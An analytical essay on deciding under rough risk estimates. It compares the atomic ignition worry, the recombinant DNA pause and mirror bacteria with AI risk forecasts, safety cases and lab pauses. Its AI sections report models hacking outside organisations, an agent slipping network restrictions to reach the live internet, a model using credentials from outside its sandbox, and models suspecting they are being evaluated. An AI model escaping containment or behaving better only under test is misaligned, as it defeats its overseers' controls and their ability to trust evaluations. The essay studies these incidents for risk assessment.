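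Compton may well have meant three in a million as a threshold, since a person can decide what risk is acceptable without knowing the actual risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, before counting future generations. But in 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the figure as an estimate of the danger. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

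Bethe was right about the physics, but before the first test there was still some chance that he and his colleagues had made a mistake. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits them with taking Teller's worry seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. The people who did the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb, and nobody outside the project reviewed their work because it was secret. Ord suggests the project could have asked one team to argue against going ahead and another to analyse the problem independently. He also doubts that a handful of scientists had the right to decide for everyone else.

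Ord's main evidence that the physicists might have been wrong is the Castle Bravo test, where scientists from the same laboratory overlooked a reaction. The comparison is fair, because an overlooked reaction could also have undermined LA-602. However, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger, the first bomb fell short of the energy needed by a factor of tens of millions, so an error of about a factor of three, like Castle Bravo's, would have made no difference. An independent check would still have been worthwhile, because it would have taken a few physicists only a few weeks.

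Stopping the American project would also not have removed all of the risk. Ord notes that if Teller had been right, a German test could have caused the same disaster. Warning the Germans might have reduced the risk further, but it would have revealed the project.

At the test in July 1945, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he thought for a moment it had. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater explosion. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics and did not really expect the sea to burn. He was more afraid that the public would turn against science if people later found that scientists had run such a risk on flimsy evidence.

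### The pause on recombinant DNA

Thirty years later, molecular biologists discussed the dangers of their work in public. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague at another laboratory asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Other researchers soon found easier ways to join DNA, which meant that many laboratories would be able to do similar work.

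In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They did not estimate how likely harm was. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

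In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. Although they could not estimate the chance of an epidemic, they ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each to a level of containment. Primate DNA, for example, seemed more dangerous than frog DNA because it was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. The organisers admitted that their first estimates would be partly intuitive and expected to revise them as they learned more. They also advised against doing a few experiments at all, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

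Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, argued for a second kind of protection, using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The rules that NIH issued in June 1976 had four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed cabinets behind airlocks, and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria survive under the conditions they would meet outside. Scientists could test whether bacteria met this limit, but nobody could say how dangerous the survivors would be.

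Researchers could tell from the ranking which experiments needed more care than others, but not whether any of them needed care at all. Gryphon's later comparison of influenza viruses had the same limitation.

Evidence soon accumulated that they had overestimated the hazards. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the more worried, spent over a year developing a weakened strain of *E. coli*. In 1977 he told the director of NIH that he now thought even the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, posed no danger to the public. Specialists in infectious disease reached a similar conclusion at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June. K-12 had been growing in laboratories since 1922 and survived poorly in the human gut, and the specialists did not think that adding foreign DNA could make it cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and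 gave the live bacteria to mice, none of which caught the virus.

NIH began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. The rules could change quickly because they were agency guidelines, and Congress had passed none of the stricter bills its members had proposed.

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, soon regretted signing the 1974 letter. He and others involved came to think that the scientists had frightened the public about an imaginary danger and burdened researchers for years. In 1978, for example, a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-containment laboratory in England. A rival group in California avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically, and produced human insulin first.

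Critics can also argue that the scientists could have learned much of this earlier. The people at Asilomar knew a lot about DNA, but few were experts on how diseases spread. The specialists at Falmouth relied partly on facts about K-12 that had been available for years. If more of these specialists had been at Asilomar, the first rules might have been milder.

Berg defended the decision for the rest of his life. The full pause lasted only about seven months, and he believed the scientists had won the public's trust by raising the problem themselves. Even so, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard in 1976 until a board of ordinary citizens had studied it. The board then allowed the research to go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

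The pause seems like sensible caution because it was short, researchers could resume whenever they liked, and they had good reason to expect useful evidence soon. The 1976 rules are harder to justify because they required strict containment for many experiments with little evidence that those experiments were dangerous. But NIH kept testing its assumptions and dropped the rules that no longer seemed necessary.

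Since then, laboratories have done a vast number of recombinant DNA experiments without causing a known epidemic. Like the safe record of the Brookhaven collider, this is poor evidence about the risk, though people sometimes take it as proof that the precautions were unnecessary. If precautions had cut the chance of an epidemic in the first decade from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, they would have been well worth taking, yet the decade would almost certainly have passed safely without them. The mouse experiment and the studies of K-12 are much better evidence because they tested how an epidemic might start.

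The same is true of the first nuclear test, in New Mexico. It would have turned out no differently if the physicists had been reckless and lucky.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Nobody can make one yet, and most researchers think it would take at least another decade.

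In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages, arguing that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. The group included immunologists, ecologists and two Nobel laureates. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had received a US government grant to work towards a mirror cell but had since given up that goal.

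The scientists argued that most natural defences against bacteria depend on the shape of molecules. An immune system recognises invaders partly by fitting its own molecules to theirs, and it uses enzymes to cut up their proteins. In the wild, viruses infect bacteria and larger microbes eat them. Reversed molecules might defeat many of these defences. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble feeding, since much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the scientists thought the bacteria might be able to grow on these alone.

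The scientists examined each natural barrier and asked whether there was good evidence that it would stop a mirror bacterium, rather than multiplying probabilities for these steps. They found no barrier they were willing to rely on, so they concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans. They also thought that once the bacteria had spread, people would probably be unable to remove them.

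The scientists described a mechanism and had evidence for parts of it, which made their argument stronger than "we cannot rule it out" would be by itself. For example, laboratory tests show that mirror proteins resist ordinary enzymes, and people born with certain immune defects can die of infections that others hardly notice. The barriers are also likely to fail together, because the same reversed shape would weaken several of them. Treating them as independent would repeat the mistake that Lipsitch and Inglesby found in Fouchier's calculation of laboratory safeguards.

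A break-even calculation suggests why the scientists did not need to estimate a probability. Suppose that giving up mirror bacteria costs the world $100 billion in lost benefits and removes only half of the risk, because somebody might make them anyway. If the worst case is the death of everyone, a loss of $80,000 trillion at $10 million a life, giving them up is worthwhile if the chance of that outcome is above 1 in 400,000. The cost may be much lower than $100 billion, since chemists can make most of the useful mirror molecules without a living organism. The calculation still depends on a judgement that the danger is not as remote as one in a billion, and people who think that mirror bacteria would starve may reject that judgement.

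Some critics doubt that mirror bacteria could flourish. Ordinary bacteria have had billions of years to adapt, and they might quickly outcompete a new organism that could eat only part of the available food. The immune system also has defences that depend less on handedness. These objections are serious, but they concern how likely the disaster is, and the experiments that could test them have hardly begun.

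Others think the warning came too early and may hinder useful research. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remain a distant prospect, and defended research on mirror molecules. The scientists who issued the warning also want most of that research to continue, but they disagree with some critics about how far restrictions should reach. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could help chemists make drugs, but it would also be a step toward building a mirror bacterium.

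In February 2025, a meeting at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there discussed mirror life, and a group of participants said that nobody should create it unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe. Scientists widely supported that position when they met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June. In Manchester in September, they debated which steps toward mirror life to restrict. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, also recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium that year.

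These are recommendations that funders and governments would have to enforce. The 2024 article had recommended that funders make clear they would not support attempts to create mirror organisms. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats behind its latest Doomsday Clock setting and criticized countries for having no coordinated plan to address it.

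A restriction disrupts the least while nobody can make a mirror bacterium and few careers or companies depend on the idea. But the evidence is also weakest at this stage, and if everyone complies, the absence of a disaster will not show whether the warning was right. Researchers can still learn more without making the organism, for instance by testing how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules or how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness. If those tests showed that natural barriers would contain mirror bacteria, there would be good reason to relax the restriction, as there was for recombinant DNA after the studies of K-12.

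## How are rough estimates used in decisions about AI?

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median answers.

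| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A single figure would combine opinions about how dangerous advanced AI is and how soon it will arrive. With separate figures for rapid and slow progress, readers can apply their own view of the speed. Ignoring anything in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance gets a total risk of 4.4 per cent by 2100. If new evidence raises that chance to 70 per cent, they can update the total to 7.6 per cent without a new survey. Such evidence arrived in November. Four researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its AI was advancing roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*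 (2026).

The difference between the columns doesn't measure how much risk a policy of slowing down would remove. Some of the experts gave lower numbers because they expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules first. Those numbers depend on governments making rules, so a government can't consistently cite them as a reason to make none. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, meaning one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, although in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about an AI catastrophe.

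Calculating a single figure also requires a probability for each scenario, and the panel's answers are hard to use for this. In an earlier survey, the panel gave slow progress a 28 per cent chance. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the experts had to choose among three scenarios. A commenter on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, added that the experts had estimated only the chance that slow progress would be the closest match to reality. One of the three has to be the closest match, even if none of them describes 2030 well. The institute agreed to correct its wording.

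The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80 per cent success to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. This is a reason to give the rapid column more weight,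 but it isn't evidence about whether the 10 per cent figure in that column is right.

### Models of misuse and accidents

Several groups have tried to estimate the risks from AI more formally. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of cyberattacks that criminals or governments might carry out with AI. The researchers split each attack into steps from a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

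Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If a new AI model brings in 50 more groups and doubles the success rate, the damage triples to $300 million. Researchers can measure how many hacking puzzles the model solves, but somebody has to judge whether a model with that score would attract 50 more groups or five, and whether it would double the success rate or raise it by a tenth. SaferAI got such judgements from experts in a Delphi study, and also from language models that imitated experts. The imitated answers cost little to produce, but they add more opinion than evidence.

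Other researchers have written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have long had to produce them. In May 2025 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example for the safeguards that stop people from misusing an AI model. Testers try to get round the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort they need. The developer then uses a mathematical model to convert that effort into expected harm, based on estimates of how many people would try and how soon they would give up. An earlier example, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, concerns an AI agent that might try to smuggle data out of a company. Testers build a deliberately hostile agent and measure how often it succeeds against the company's defences. The argument holds only if the testers' agent is at least as good at smuggling out data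 as a real hostile agent would be.

Milder accidents have begun to provide some data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked outside organisations, several of them during security tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Most estimates of AI risk lack a measured rate like this. However, the rate applies to test conditions in one period, and each new model may behave differently from the last. It also doesn't measure how bad the worst incident could be.

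European regulators have asked AI developers to estimate risks but have not prescribed a method. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of four kinds of harm: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They may express the result as a percentage and a sum in euros, or with a word such as "moderate". They must also define levels of risk in advance, say which levels they will accept, and justify the choice.

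| Approach | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyberattack models | Scores on hacking tests | How far a given score changes the number and success of attacks |
| Clymer's safety case for misuse | Effort testers need to get round the safeguards | How many people would try, how long they would persist, how much harm they would do |
| Korbak's safety case for an AI agent | How often the testers' hostile agent succeeds | Whether a real agent could do better, and whether real use resembles the test |
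| EU code of practice | Test results and reports of incidents | Probability, severity and the acceptable level of risk |

In all four rows, researchers can measure what an AI system does in a test, but people have to judge what would happen as a result outside it. Fouchier and his critics were in the same position over laboratory-made influenza, because they had accident records for the first step and very little evidence about the later ones.

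### A curve that reaches infinity

Adding detail to a model does not necessarily make it less dependent on judgement. A well-known example is the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecasters simulated many possible futures to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One of their two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every few months.

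A steady doubling time gives exponential growth. The forecasters gave a little under half of the weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, the third 4.05, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months,

so on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years.

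titotal's critique, published in June 2025, argued that there was little evidence for this curve and that it largely determined the answer. Because every path reaches infinity by a fixed date, even a drastic change to the starting point hardly matters. Suppose that AI can now do 15-minute tasks and needs to reach tasks that take a month of full-time work, or 160 hours. The next table compares this with a starting point 60 times lower.

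| Time horizon today | Steady doubling every 5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 76 months | 40 months |

On the faster curve, assuming today's AI is 60 times worse delays the result by only nine months. The measured current time horizon therefore affects the result much less than the shape of the curve, which is set by judgment.

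The forecasters answered that the curve must eventually bend upwards, because an AI that could do tasks of any length as reliably as people do would have an infinite time horizon. That is a fair reason to expect a bend at some point, but it does not show that the bend has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right amount. The same question came up again when the group released a new model in December 2025. A commenter on titotal's critique tried that model and found that one parameter, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, was crucial.

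The new model put full automation of coding several years later than the old one had. In November 2026, after the METR report, the group shortened its timelines. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would probably happen in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50 per cent. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months. The group deserves credit for publishing and revising its models. But a forecast that moves by years in each direction within about 18 months is a weak basis for any decision that depends on the exact date. It can still help someone decide whether to prepare for both early and late dates.

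### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of the tests. Anthropic ran the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, after weakening the restrictions. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

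To estimate the probability of a disaster from the measured rate of 3.1 per cent, someone has to judge how often the model will meet such an opportunity in real use, how much damage it could do, and whether it behaves the same way outside a test. The last judgement is especially uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate will be too low. Anthropic itself says that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

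A reader told that the risk is "low" has the same problem Rabi had when Fermi said "remote", because neither word gives a probability. In October 2025 Anthropic had called the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, "very low, but not completely negligible". If both ratings use the same scale, the risk has grown, but a reader can't tell whether it has doubled or increased a hundredfold. A risk of one in 100 would justify very different precautions from a risk of one in a million, yet either could be called low. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a percentage would look more exact than the evidence allows, but a range would avoid that problem. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 10 per cent, which is crude but specific enough for a reader to dispute.

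### A pause because an assumption failed

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI was training an agent to find information in a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The company had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

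OpenAI could justify this pause without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because a safety case no longer supports any conclusion about the risk once one of its assumptions turns out to be false. The failed assumption also determined what the company had to do before resuming. This makes the decision easier to examine than an earlier pause after OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described that incident as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

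However, a safety case can prompt a pause only after somebody notices that an assumption is false. The Hugging Face models had also escaped from an environment meant to isolate them. After July, it would have been sensible to assume a fairly high chance that isolation would fail, and to ask what would happen if it did. A week after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears with each advance in capability.

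Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies should slow down in predictable and verifiable ways, and not just through "ad hoc decisions". OpenAI has since proposed that the industry agree on capability thresholds that no developer would cross without showing that its safeguards were good enough (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Astronomers similarly agreed on one per cent as the threshold for announcing a possible asteroid strike, but they could calculate the probability, whereas developers would have to judge how much monitoring is enough.

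### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

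Amodei had no failed assumption to point to, so he had to justify the delay by what he expected to happen. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), had made the general case. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This rough estimate gives a date and a loss but no probability. He also argued from the value of information. He thought that calls to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now they could learn a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

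Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the risk from AI depends on what people do, and isn't fixed as it would be if we were rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". This is clearly right, and it is another reason to prefer conditional estimates. He also claims that the right choices can make the risk very small. That is itself an estimate, and Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

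The AI Futures Project estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days. The group also modelled Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

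| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| The same | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
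| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The estimated delay from a six-week wait is only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. This is equivalent to losing 5 to 7 per cent of the company's progress during those weeks. Repeated waits have a larger effect because they slow every round of improvement, although researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much a new model contributes to research, and outsiders have little data on that. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low and describes the estimates for the longer waits as medians of very wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's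 estimates roughly agree with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because they used the same group's model.

The model also estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, whereas Amodei wanted Anthropic's next AI model to be better aligned and harder to steal. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile for that purpose even if it didn't postpone those capabilities at all. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* explains that Amodei considers the delay significant because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is therefore a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but the size of that sacrifice doesn't show how much risk the delay removes. If the aim is the extra year or two that Amodei wrote about in September, the modelled delay is far too short, even if the model is wrong by a factor of ten.

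Outsiders also cannot easily check what Anthropic has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it listed as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. The blog takes this as evidence that something really was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences.

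### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". According to the second edition, from February 2026, AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

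There is a good case for demanding stronger evidence first. The panel's estimates rest on judgement, the AI Futures Project's timelines have moved both earlier and later, and rules can outlast the reasons for them, as biologists found with the early restrictions on recombinant DNA. If Amodei is right about 2023, a pause then would have used up political support and taught researchers little. The METR report that alarmed many people in November 2026 is also hard to evaluate, because Anthropic redacted the most important data. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones thought the report was missing too much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about AI, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence of better quality.

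But someone who demands better evidence should also say where it will come from and when. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare the demand to the tobacco industry's long insistence that the science on smoking was unsettled. They argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to document their systems and report incidents. This seems the best answer to part of the dilemma. Some of the missing evidence already exists inside the companies. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because competitors could use it to speed up their own research, but a regulator or auditor could see the data without publishing it. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, but that access depends on the company's own policy.

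A government can also prepare to act before deciding whether it must. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that people could sign it without believing that the evidence already justified a slowdown. Developing these methods would cost little compared with a slowdown. The work would be wasted if AI turned out to be safe or progress stalled, but a government that waited for conclusive evidence before starting might not finish in time.

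Neither step fully removes the dilemma. More disclosure would improve the measured inputs, such as how much AI speeds up research and how often agents break out of their restrictions. It would help less in estimating whether a more capable system that broke out would cause a catastrophe. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block the training or release of a dangerous model, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily. Under such a process, officials would still have to act on rough estimates, but they would have to say which ones they relied on.
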